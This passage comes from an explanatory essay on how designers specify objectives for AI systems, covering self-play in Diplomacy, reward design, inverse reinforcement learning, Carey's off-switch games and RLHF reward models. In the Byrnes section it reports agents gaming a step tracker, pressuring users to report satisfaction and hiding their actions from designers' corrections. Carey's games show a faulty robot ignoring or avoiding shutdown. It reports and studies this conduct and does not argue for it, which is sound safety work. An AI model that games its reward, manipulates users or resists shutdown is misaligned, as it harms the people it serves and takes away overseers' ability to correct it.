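where C is the number of centres a player holds. If three survivors hold 17, 10 and 7 centres, they score about 0.66, 0.23 and 0.11. All the scores in a game add up to 1, so seven equally good players would average about 0.14 each.

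DORA became superhuman at a two-player version, France against Austria. The researchers then tested it in the seven-player game with agents trained on human games. One of these agents did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but a single DORA also underperformed against six of them. The researchers concluded that DORA had probably learned, through self-play, a way of playing that does not fit with how people play.

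Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road and can pass safely only if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right. An agent that trains with copies of itself may learn to keep left and never have an accident. Among people who keep right, it would crash every time. Neither more training nor a more accurate reward would help, because the agent's training score is already perfect.

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a well-designed self-play method can find a strategy that does not lose on average against any opponent. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that this guarantee disappears once players have to cooperate. They give the example of agents that invent a language among themselves, which would almost certainly not be English.

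Starting self-play from a network that imitates people helped, but the agent still drifted away from human conventions. The team therefore kept the human data in the objective throughout training:

utility = expected score − λ · (distance from human-like play)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The λ here is unrelated to PPO's. As planning continues, the probability of each move approaches a value proportional to

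(probability that a person plays it) · exp(expected score / λ)

Suppose people play move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but B has an expected score 0.1 higher.

| λ | Probability of playing B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% |

The larger λ is, the more closely the agent imitates human play and the less it pursues the score. The team's agent, Diplodocus, modeled the other players as having a range of λ values but used a low λ itself, so it could anticipate human-like play while mostly pursuing the score.

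The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus, along with some other agents, in a 200-game tournament. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous, and the 62 people ranged from beginners to experts. Among the 48 participants who played more than two games, the two versions had the highest average scores, and they ranked first and third by Elo rating. Such rankings are rough because some players entered only a few games, but the contrast with DORA is large.

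Human data served a different purpose in Diplomacy than in Go. The rules of Go describe everything AlphaGo Zero would face, so human games could add only advice on how to play. In Diplomacy, the other six players are part of the environment, and human games correct a simulator that wrongly models them as copies of the agent. R1-Zero's mixing of languages is a similar case, because its reward did not account for the person reading the answer.

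### What the designers still supplied

Even the three systems that learned without human demonstrations during reinforcement learning depended on a good deal of human work.

| | AlphaGo Zero | R1-Zero | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Exact rules, used to simulate moves | A template that asks for reasoning before the answer | Exact rules, with copies of itself as opponents |
| Problems | Positions from its own games | Questions with answers that a program can check | Positions from its own games |
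| Measure of success | A formal scoring rule for Go | Reference answers, tests and a format check | Supply centres, squared in a draw |
| Starting point | Random network | Base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens | Random network |
| Built-in structure | Grid-shaped input, board symmetries | Same general design as the base model | A search that varies orders near one place on the map |

Some of these choices affected the objective. Human scoring rules for Go are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries, so AlphaGo Zero trained under Tromp–Taylor rules. Its evaluation games used Chinese rules. The training reward was therefore a proxy for winning under Chinese rules, although evidently a very good one.

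DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training problems because checking them was too difficult, so the model practised only the kinds of mathematics the team could check.

The base model contributed the most. Guo and colleagues say that its training text included a lot of mathematics and code, and so a significant amount of worked reasoning. Some web pages in that text also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, which may have passed on knowledge indirectly. R1-Zero received no worked solutions during reinforcement learning, but it started from a model already trained on many of them, and with whatever values that model had learned from the text. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, started without any examples of good play.

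DORA's designers had to help it find good moves, because a player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders. Choosing combinations at random worked poorly, so the search took combinations that looked promising and changed the orders for units around one place on the map. This assumes that nearby units need to coordinate, which is knowledge about Diplomacy that is not in the reward.

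### Sutton, Brooks and the value of built-in knowledge

Researchers have long disagreed about whether these systems owe their success to learning or to design. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation have been the most effective by a large margin. Computing gets exponentially cheaper, so far more of it becomes available within a little more than the length of a typical project. Researchers usually plan as if the available computing power were fixed, which makes building in human knowledge look like one of the few ways to improve. Sutton concludes that designers should build in only methods for discovering structure and leave out their own ideas about such things as space, objects and symmetries.

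In *A Better Lesson*, Brooks replied to Sutton a week later. According to *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), a response to both Sutton and Brooks, Brooks objected that the successes Sutton cites depended on human ingenuity, because people chose the designs and architectures that made search and learning work. A reader quotes Brooks's post as saying that a person still has to design a specific network for most machine-learning problems.

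AlphaGo Zero supports both Brooks and Sutton. It is not pure by Sutton's standard, because its designers built in the symmetries of the board. The Elo figures also support Brooks, because the two improvements to the network were each worth more than AlphaGo Zero's entire lead over a version that used human knowledge, though the comparison is rough because the tests used different conditions. In Sutton's favour, the better network design came from image recognition, and inventing it required no understanding of Go. Silver and colleagues list only four pieces of knowledge they would have to replace for the program to learn another game of the same type: the rules, the scoring, the shape of the board and its symmetries.

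The two men therefore disagree more about which human contributions will last than about whether people contribute. A general design can be used again on the next task, unlike a list of good Go moves. But their dispute is about how a system finds solutions once it has an objective, which Go provides and most tasks do not.

### Rewards from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) extend the argument to the objective. They object to rewards based on "human prejudgement", where an expert rates an action before anyone has seen its consequences, because an agent trained this way cannot discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate. They also warn that an agent that imitates people can inherit their flawed methods of thought. An agent trained on the human reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and only contact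 with the world could have corrected it.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes "grounded" rewards, which come from what happens in the environment. People can still provide them. Someone who eats a cake and says whether it was tasty gives a grounded reward, but an expert who rates the recipe does not, because the rating comes before anyone has tasted the result. David Silver, who co-wrote the paper, gave a further motive in a talk reported by Physics World. He said that giving an AI the knowledge people already have does not answer the deepest question, which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

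A grounded signal is still a proxy. Silver and Sutton's list of possible rewards includes cost, profit, likes and exam results. The hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted cost, a quantity taken directly from the world, and it underestimated the needs of Black patients. The bias entered through the choice to measure cost, even though no expert had prejudged the patients.

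Silver and Sutton propose letting the user guide the choice. If the user says "improve my fitness", a neural network could combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, then adjust the combination based on whether the user reports being satisfied. A small amount of human feedback would direct a large amount of learning.

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that this would fail with a sufficiently capable agent. If the reward includes steps counted by a wearable tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it includes the user's reported satisfaction, the agent could pressure the user into reporting satisfaction. Byrnes adds that adjusting the weights on these measures does not help if every available combination rewards something harmful.

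Byrnes expects the usual tuning by trial and error to work for a long time and then fail, because an agent that plans well enough will see the designers' corrections as an obstacle and hide what it is doing. Rewarding only short-term results might prevent this, but the agent would then lack the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

He proposes designing rewards much more deliberately. *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, a later essay of his, observes that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning may spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. The essay also gives an example of how hard the choice is. A penalty for lying sounds good, but in practice it is a penalty for being caught lying, because the reward function can only punish the lies it detects.

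Byrnes takes human social instincts as a model. He thinks the brain also learns by reinforcement, and that its built-in rewards lead most people to care about others and follow norms even when nobody is watching. In *Reward Function Design* he suggests this works because the brain's reward depends partly on a person's own thoughts. For example, people can feel proud when they imagine a friend's approval, or distressed when they believe a distant friend is suffering. Almost all rewards in AI research, by contrast, depend only on visible behaviour and its effects.

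Byrnes says that neither he nor anyone else knows how to build such a reward. Human instincts would be an imperfect model in any case. One of his examples of pride is a person who enjoys mocking a stranger's jeans because his friends would approve, and a designer who copied that instinct would copy the prejudice too.

Byrnes predicts disaster from agents far more capable than those in any of these experiments, so the results from Go and mathematics cannot test his prediction. Pan and colleagues' finding that stronger agents sometimes exploit a faulty reward more severely lends some support to his concern, but the failures they saw were visible and easy to correct. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says that he does not claim to have the answers and that making such systems safe needs an enormous amount of research.

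One reader of Byrnes's essay also questions how much rewards explain. Byrnes had contrasted how easily people learn to drive with the years of expert work that self-driving cars have needed. The reader replies that new drivers already have years of experience of the world, and that people have redesigned roads over decades to suit human abilities. On this view, what a learner starts with and where it learns can matter more than its reward, as they did for R1-Zero and DORA.

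## Inferring the objective from what people write and do

An agent that maximises a written reward treats that reward as final, including any mistakes in it. A designer can instead build a system that starts out uncertain about its objective and infers it, using the written reward or people's behaviour as evidence of what they want. This inference requires assumptions about how people's words and actions relate to their aims, and those assumptions also come from the designer.

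### A written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. Her reward works for dirt and grass but leaves out lava, because she never thought of it. A robot that follows the reward literally will drive through lava whenever that is the shortest way.

Their remedy assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it produces good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by her true reward. If w is a possible true reward and v is the one she wrote, then

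P(v | w) = exp(β · U(v, w)) / Z(w)

U(v, w) is the average total of true reward w that a robot earns in the training environment when it follows v. β measures how reliably she picks good rewards, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written. By Bayes' rule, the probability that w is the true reward is

P(w | v) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · U(v, w)) / Z(w)

where P(w) is the prior.

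Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one over six squares of dirt and the other over four squares of grass. The written reward is −1 per square of dirt, −2 per square of grass and 0 per square of lava, so the robot takes the dirt route. Suppose also that β is 1 and that there are three rewards the designer could have written or could really want, all equally likely beforehand.

| Possible true reward | Dirt route | Grass route | Chance of writing what she wrote | Probability afterwards |
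|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | −6 | −8 | 0.47 | 45% |
| As written, but −10 for lava | −6 | −8 | 0.47 | 45% |
| Grass as good as dirt (−1 each) | −6 | −4 | 0.11 | 10% |

The 0.47 comes from e⁻⁶ / (2e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸), since two of the three rewards lead the robot over dirt and one leads it over grass. What she wrote is evidence about grass but not about lava, because the first two rewards produce the same behaviour on a map without lava.

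On a new map, the direct route crosses three squares of dirt and one of lava, and the detour crosses eight squares of dirt. The direct route scores −13 if lava is bad and −3 otherwise, for an average of about −7.5. The detour scores −8 in both cases, so a robot that maximises the average drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour. They acknowledge that the same caution would make the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

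They tested the method on small grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain, the method reliably kept it off the lava, but the literal reading did not. The method also worked when two sensors whose readings had always matched in training gave conflicting readings for lava, one indicating the target and the other grass. The robot went to the real target, where both readings matched.

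In a harder version, the robot had only 50 raw measurements per square and no indicator for lava. The method worked about as well when the designer's reward was a linear function of those measurements. It did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that could label squares only as dirt, grass or target, since the classifier was quite likely to label at least one square of lava as the target. The researchers wrote the faulty rewards themselves or drew them at random, rather than collecting them from human designers.

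The designer still makes several choices that affect the answer.

- She picks the features and the candidate rewards. If no candidate in the example penalised lava, the robot would cross it with full confidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the features were the colour values of each square, probably no linear reward would come close to the true one.
- She picks the prior. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, assumes little about the possible true rewards, but it still needs a prior over them.
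- She picks β. Raising it from 1 to 3 in the example cuts the probability that grass is as good as dirt from 10% to 0.25%. In one of the paper's approximations, β is the number of demonstrations the robot pretends to have seen.
- She picks a reference point for the worst case. If the features of one action are all set to zero, a cautious robot takes that action unless another is better under every candidate reward. Using the average features from training as the zero point worked best, perhaps because the test maps resembled the training map.

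The method also assumes that the written reward works where the designer tried it, but many of Booth and colleagues' experts wrote rewards that were valid only in some layouts. With a high β, a robot might infer that the expert whose agent never left the water wanted it to drink forever. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each environment, and the program combines these as independent evidence. This was easier for designers and gave better results than writing one reward for all the environments.

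### From behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell formalized the problem in 2000. If a system is supposed to learn what people want and pursue it, it matters a great deal whether the inferred reward is what they wanted, but this hardly matters for some researchers, who use the method only to imitate an expert.

The program needs a behavioural model, which is a rule for how a person with a given reward would act. Three are standard.

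- Optimality: the person always takes a best action.
- Boltzmann rationality: the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β · Q), where Q is the return the action can lead to. Better actions are more likely, but mistakes happen.
- Maximal causal entropy: the person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. This favours plans that survive mistakes, such as a direct train over a slightly faster route with several changes.

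Even a correct model leaves the reward ambiguous. For example, potential-based hints don't change the best policy, so nobody can tell from optimal behaviour whether a person's reward includes them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that under the standard models this ambiguity does no harm if the robot uses the learned reward in the environment where it learned it. It also proves that good behaviour isn't guaranteed in a new environment, where a learned reward is supposed to be more useful than a copied policy.

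A single action can also be ambiguous. Suppose a person wants either tea, which she can get only in the kitchen, or a snack, which she can get in the kitchen or at the shop. If both wishes are equally likely beforehand and she picks at random between equally good options, seeing her go to the kitchen raises the probability that she wants tea to only two-thirds. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that this kind of ambiguity limits what an assistant can infer even if the person is perfectly rational, and treats this as a basic limit on assistants that learn this way.

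### Reward and reasoning style

Observing people in many environments can remove some of this ambiguity if they act optimally. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) identifies a kind of ambiguity that remains however much a program observes. The paper describes a person by a reward and a "planner" that turns the reward into behaviour and contains all her biases and errors. The program observes only the behaviour, not the reward or the planner.

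Suppose a woman walks round a rug nine times in ten and crosses it the other time. Three descriptions fit equally well.

| How she chooses | Her reward for going round, compared with crossing | Chance of going round | What a helpful robot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: probability proportional to exp(reward) | 2.2 higher | 90% | Keep off the rug |
| Random: the same odds whatever she wants | Equal | 90% | Either |
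| Anti-rational: probability proportional to exp(−reward) | 2.2 lower | 90% | Cross the rug |

Watching her a thousand more times would only make the 90% figure more precise. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. They also cite an earlier theorem showing that, whatever policy a robot follows, some reward it cannot rule out makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

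The usual remedy for such problems is to prefer the simplest explanation, the one with the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. Any pair of planner and reward that fits the behaviour can generate it, so the pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour. The random description is close to that limit, because it is just a record of the behaviour and a reward of zero. A similar construction gives a rational description, in which the person wants exactly what she does and never errs, and the anti-rational version only adds two minus signs. The true pair should be more complex than any of these, because it also has to record which of her actions are mistakes and how large they are. For instance, people's estimates of prices drift towards irrelevant numbers they have just seen, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

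The claim about the true pair is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, so these judgements seem to contain information that isn't in the behaviour. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, and Leike and Hutter found the same gap in definitions of a neutral prior. But the problem of the minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, because reversing both parts of the true pair, whatever it is, gives a pair of about the same length with the opposite goal.

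Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the designer has to add normative assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as approximately rational. Nobody believes that people are anti-rational, but the program cannot rule this out from their behaviour alone. People often agree when they judge one another's motives, so they must share some such assumptions.

Examining how a person reaches a decision might help reveal their objective. In one of the paper's examples, Alice holds a full house at poker that only four tens can beat, and she calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, given the odds, that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, given his confidence, that he has the tens. If she were a program, we could tell which from her code, provided the variable names meant what they seem to mean. With a human brain, someone would first have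 to work out which parts represent what.

### How accurate the model of people has to be

Developers usually assume that people are rational apart from random errors. This assumption is wrong in known ways, so in practice it matters how much it distorts the inferred reward.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that the distortion can be large. In one of its grid worlds, a person who looks at most four steps ahead heads for a small reward at the bottom because the larger one at the top is out of sight. A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the top reward can't be much better. Across the tests, assuming Boltzmann rationality when it was false harmed reward inference much more than the irrationality itself did. When the program had the correct model of the person's bias, the bias sometimes even made the reward easier to infer.

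Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that a small error in the model of human behavior can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of recorded actions on a continuous scale, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but leads the program to infer a badly wrong reward. The construction is contrived, because the person has to depart from the model at precisely the recorded actions.

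They also prove a reassuring result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) · average divergence between real and assumed behaviour

This holds if the logarithm of the probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward's parameters, where c measures how strongly concave it is. Roughly, this means that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Many natural models meet this condition, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where it fails.

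In their experiments, the error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the model of the person improved. They simulated people who were short-sighted, who overestimated their control over events, or who were still learning the task. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A program that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land, and its estimate improved as its model came closer to how they played.

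*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. It examines when a program with the wrong model still learns a reward that has the same best policies as the true one, or that ranks all policies the same way. The optimality model tolerates no error. With the Boltzmann model, the learned reward still ranks all policies correctly if only β is wrong, and it still has the right best policies as long as the person's most likely actions are the best ones. None of the three standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about what the person's actions lead to.

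That test counts any difference as a failure, so *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures the size of the error. Its scale runs from 0, where two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1. The paper proves that if the assumed discount factor differs even slightly from the person's, the error can reach 0.5, where the two rewards have almost nothing in common.

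Potential-based hints help explain why. Suppose the program uses γ = 0.99 when the person's true value is 0.991. The program can add any hint of the form 0.99 · Φ(s') − Φ(s) to its inferred reward without changing the behaviour it predicts. If a robot later optimises that reward with the true discount factor, the hints no longer cancel, and each step into a state leaves a remainder of −0.001 · Φ(s'). With a potential of 10,000, the remainder is −10, which would far outweigh a reward of 1 for finishing the task. This mistake is plausible because studies of how people discount the future give widely varying estimates and suggest that people don't discount at a constant rate.

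Hong and colleagues, however, prove that a small error in the discount factor causes only a small error in the reward. The results differ mostly because Skalse and Abate let the program consider many more rewards. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the program had to find one number, such as the position of the landing pad, and their proofs assume that a single reward fits the data best. Skalse and Abate mostly allow any reward for any step, including one with a potential of 10,000. They accept that ruling out some rewards in advance could avoid the problem, provided the true reward is still allowed.

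Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between the rewards' parameters. A reward of 0.001 for reaching the lamp and a penalty of 0.001 for reaching it are very close by that measure, though they call for opposite behaviour. Together, the results suggest that inference works well when the designer already knows the form of the reward and is missing only a few numbers. The inferred reward depends more on the model of the person when the designer rules out fewer rewards.

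Newer work tries to improve the model instead of assuming it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tries to estimate people's biases from their behaviour, including biases that come from what they pay attention to. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the common assumption that a person's policy stays fixed, and infers preferences from someone who is still learning. Such methods still need some starting assumptions. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour on similar tasks, and found this difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

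*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when an expert is slightly mistaken about the objective, the learned reward works in new environments about as well as the expert's mistaken objective would, and that no number of demonstrations removes the remaining error.

### Uncertain systems that resist correction

A system that is unsure of its objective may accept correction. If a person orders it to shut down, the order is evidence that carrying on would be bad, so the system has a reason to obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a result of this kind in a 2017 paper on off switches. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) points out that such results assume the system has the right beliefs about what people might want, and constructs games in which those beliefs are wrong.

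In Carey's basic game, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which, and she advises the robot. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the robot counts the −50 as +54. A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever she advises, because it expects that action to be worth at least 2. There is a 5% chance that the robot is faulty and the risky action is harmful, so even with the best advice the human can expect only 0.5 · 2 + 0.45 · 1 − 0.05 · 50 = −1.05.

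Carey then adds a shutdown button, which works only after the risky action and before its reward arrives. Shutting down is worth 0.

| Design | What the faulty robot does when the action is harmful | Best result the human can expect |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey | Ignores the order | Negative |
| Fixed code makes it obey | Shuts down | At least 0.9 |
| Fixed code, but it can avoid the button | Avoids the button | Negative |
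| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working robot | 0 |
| Shutting down pays what it expects from carrying on, and avoiding the button costs a little | Shuts down | At least 0.9 |
| The same payment, but avoiding the button earns a little | Avoids the button | Negative |

The human can get 0.9 by always advising the safe action and ordering a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one anyway. A working robot then earns 1, and a faulty one earns 0.

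The faulty robot is uncertain whether the action is worth 2 or 54, but neither value gives it a reason to stop.

These failures depend on the faulty robot giving the true formula zero probability. Suppose it gave that formula a probability of 1% instead. If the true formula were correct, the human would order a shutdown whenever the action was harmful, which is about half the time. If the faulty formula were correct, she would do so only by mistake, at most about one time in 200. The order would therefore raise the probability of the true formula to about 50%. The robot would then value carrying on at about −11, so it would obey. Giving a small probability to other formulas can be enough to prevent these failures, as long as the true formula is among them.

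Carey doubts that designers can provide this for every error. A system would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so designers will use shortcuts that may contain mistakes.

Milli and colleagues had proposed a safeguard that doesn't require the designer to foresee the error. The robot obeys for a trial period, checks whether its model predicts the human's orders, and keeps obeying if the predictions are wrong. Carey replies that this safeguard fails if the robot can't tell two actions apart. Suppose the robot treats a good action and a bad one as the same, and always performs the bad one. Its predictions look perfect during the trial, but afterwards it does the bad action every time, so it never shuts down if shutting down was the good action.

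Carey suggests giving the system a small, separately verified module that can override the rest of it, and some incentive to keep that module. Carey thinks this could be done in a system that learns people's values, but the games show how hard it is to get the incentive right. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, accepts the main point, that a system can still resist correction if its uncertainty about the reward is poorly specified.

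Armstrong and Mindermann raise a different worry, that even if the beliefs are right, a robot that serves an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person.

### Extrapolated wishes

The most ambitious proposal of this kind is to infer what people would want if they were wiser, instead of what they want now. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the objective for a very powerful AI. In a simple case, someone asks for one of two boxes because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in the other box. A helpful system would give him the box with the diamond. In the general version, quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI should predict what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown further together, then act on the wishes that converge. Yudkowsky later explained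 that where wishes don't converge, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not decide the matter itself.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Tarleton, 2010) presents this indirect objective as an alternative to programming in a particular moral theory, which would be hard to do and to justify. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) makes a similar case. Past generations held moral views that now seem terrible, so present views probably contain serious errors too, and a powerful AI with those views built in might make the errors permanent. An indirect objective allows for moral progress. It also gives rival groups less reason to fight over the AI's values, since each can expect its own views to win once everyone is better informed.

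The programmers would still have to choose whose wishes count. They might include only living adults, or also children, future people and animals, and the wishes that converge could differ in each case. Bostrom recognised this as an open choice. The same choice arises for much simpler systems. Hong and colleagues note that reward learning in general doesn't specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values.

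Designers also choose the method of extrapolation. Suppose a man is carrying on a family feud. If he knew more about how it started, he might want to end it. But if he admires loyalty above everything, becoming more like the person he wishes he were might lead him to pursue it harder. The result may depend on which change the AI imagines first and how far it takes each one. To do this, the AI also has to separate his values from his mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that it can't learn to do that from his behaviour alone.

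Yudkowsky called the essay obsolete almost as soon as it appeared. LessWrong's older page on the idea says the two main problems are that people's values may not converge and that nobody knows how to build such a system. It quotes the remark that writing such a system as an ordinary program would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless".

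## Reward models and written criteria for language models

Developers of language models also infer an objective from people, but they ask for judgements instead of watching behaviour. They collect opinions on sample answers and train a reward model to predict them, because a program can check the answer to a sum but not whether an explanation is clear or a refusal tactful. Biases can enter the reward model through the instructions given to raters, the choice of raters, the handling of disagreement, and the language model that the reward model starts from.

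### From comparisons to a score

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in four steps.

1. Raters compare answers that a language model has written to the same prompt.
2. If several raters judged the same answers, the developer combines their judgements.
3. The developer trains a reward model on the results, so that it can score any answer.
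4. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that score higher.

The third step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the one that most developers use, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts that raters will split evenly. If A is ahead by 1, it predicts that 73% will choose A, and if A is ahead by 3, 95%. For each comparison, the training error is

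error = log(1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

The loss is about 0.05 if the chosen answer was already ahead by 3 and about 3.05 if it was behind by 3, so training mostly corrects scores that put the rejected answer far ahead. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change it.

The last step usually includes a penalty for drifting from the original language model, like the penalty that kept Diplodocus close to human play in Diplomacy. If the penalty is weak, a small error in the scores can have a large effect on the finished model. The reward model must also score answers unlike any that raters saw, because training moves the language model further and further from the answers in the original comparisons (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*).

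Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, most often with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The raters' judgements matter just as much with this approach.

### What raters are asked, and who they are

Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can have, and says that developers rarely make clear which one they intend.

| Role of the raters | A question that suits it | If the developer disagrees with them |
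|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' own judgement | "Which best fits company policy?" | It can overrule them |
| Give evidence of facts or of public opinion | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | It should weigh what they say |
| Decide on behalf of the public | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | It should follow them |

Quality checks can defeat the purpose of asking raters for their own opinions. If a company drops raters who often depart from "gold" answers written by its staff, the remaining raters will mostly share the staff's views, even though nobody told them to. Checking that raters agree with one another makes sense for questions of fact, but Coyne points out that there is no reason to expect much agreement on questions of value.

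Raters don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, ten people repeated earlier comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 cases. The researchers then tested models only on comparisons where the rater had called one answer "much better". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes using such inconsistency to check whether a rating reflects a real preference.

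In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues measured how much the choice of raters matters. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. Raters of the same answer gave different ratings in 85% of cases. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

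The team then trained seven small language models by DPO, using feedback from one group at a time. On a 100-point scale, models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 4.9 points, and training on white participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 4.6.

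These effects are modest, and people within each group also disagreed a good deal. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, gave the final scores. Although it agreed with human experts 85% of the time, "more emotionally aware" here means more aware by its standard, which may be closer to some groups' standards than to others'.

### What averaging does to disagreement

Giving each answer a single score requires combining the preferences of raters who disagree. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited comparisons and if each answer can be given any score, the Bradley–Terry method ranks answers by their Borda score, the probability that a random rater prefers the answer to another one drawn at random from the sample.

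Suppose a chatbot has three possible replies to a question about a contested law: a blunt opinion, a cautious summary and a refusal. Seventy per cent of raters rank them in that order. The other 30 per cent put the summary first, the refusal second and the blunt opinion last.

| Answers in the sample | Score of the blunt opinion | Score of the summary |
|---|---|---|
| One of each | 70% | 65% |
| One of each, plus a reworded refusal | 70% | 77% |

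Adding the extra refusal to the sample makes the summary win, although no rater has changed their mind and 70% still prefer the blunt opinion to the summary. The result depends on how often the language model that wrote the sample happened to refuse. Halpern and colleagues regard such near-duplicates as a particular problem for language models, which produce many versions of the same answer.

The Borda rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, and its critics say this rewards blandness. Many developers instead take a majority vote on each pair before training. The ranking then depends on how many of these votes an answer wins, so the blunt opinion comes first in both rows and the 30% have no influence. The choice between the two methods therefore determines how much a minority's strong objection counts.

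In Ali and colleagues' experiment, how disagreement among raters was handled had a larger effect than the raters' background. Training on every individual rating lowered toxicity by 24 points and training on average ratings by 23, but training on majority votes lowered it by only 16. Using only answers on which all raters agreed lowered it by 4. Some of the difference may come from the amount of data, since all raters agreed on few answers.

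### Whose opinions reward models favour

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven open reward models score every possible answer to questions from American opinion surveys, then converted the scores into percentages and compared them with how 60 demographic groups had answered. How closely a model matched people overall depended mostly on the model, but which groups it matched better was largely the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and groups with more extreme political views poorly. Instructing a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not reliably improve the match.

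A reward model that scores every answer about equally will most closely match a group whose members are evenly divided, so a close match does not necessarily indicate shared opinions. Most of the models date from 2023, and newer ones may match different groups.

A reward model's biases can come from its raters. They can also come from the language model it usually starts as a copy of, which already has biases from learning to predict text.

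### What the base model contributes

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases From Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and the rest on Google's Gemma. They asked each one questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, a Gemma-based reward model had scored versions of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same comparisons, had scored "Freedom" highest.

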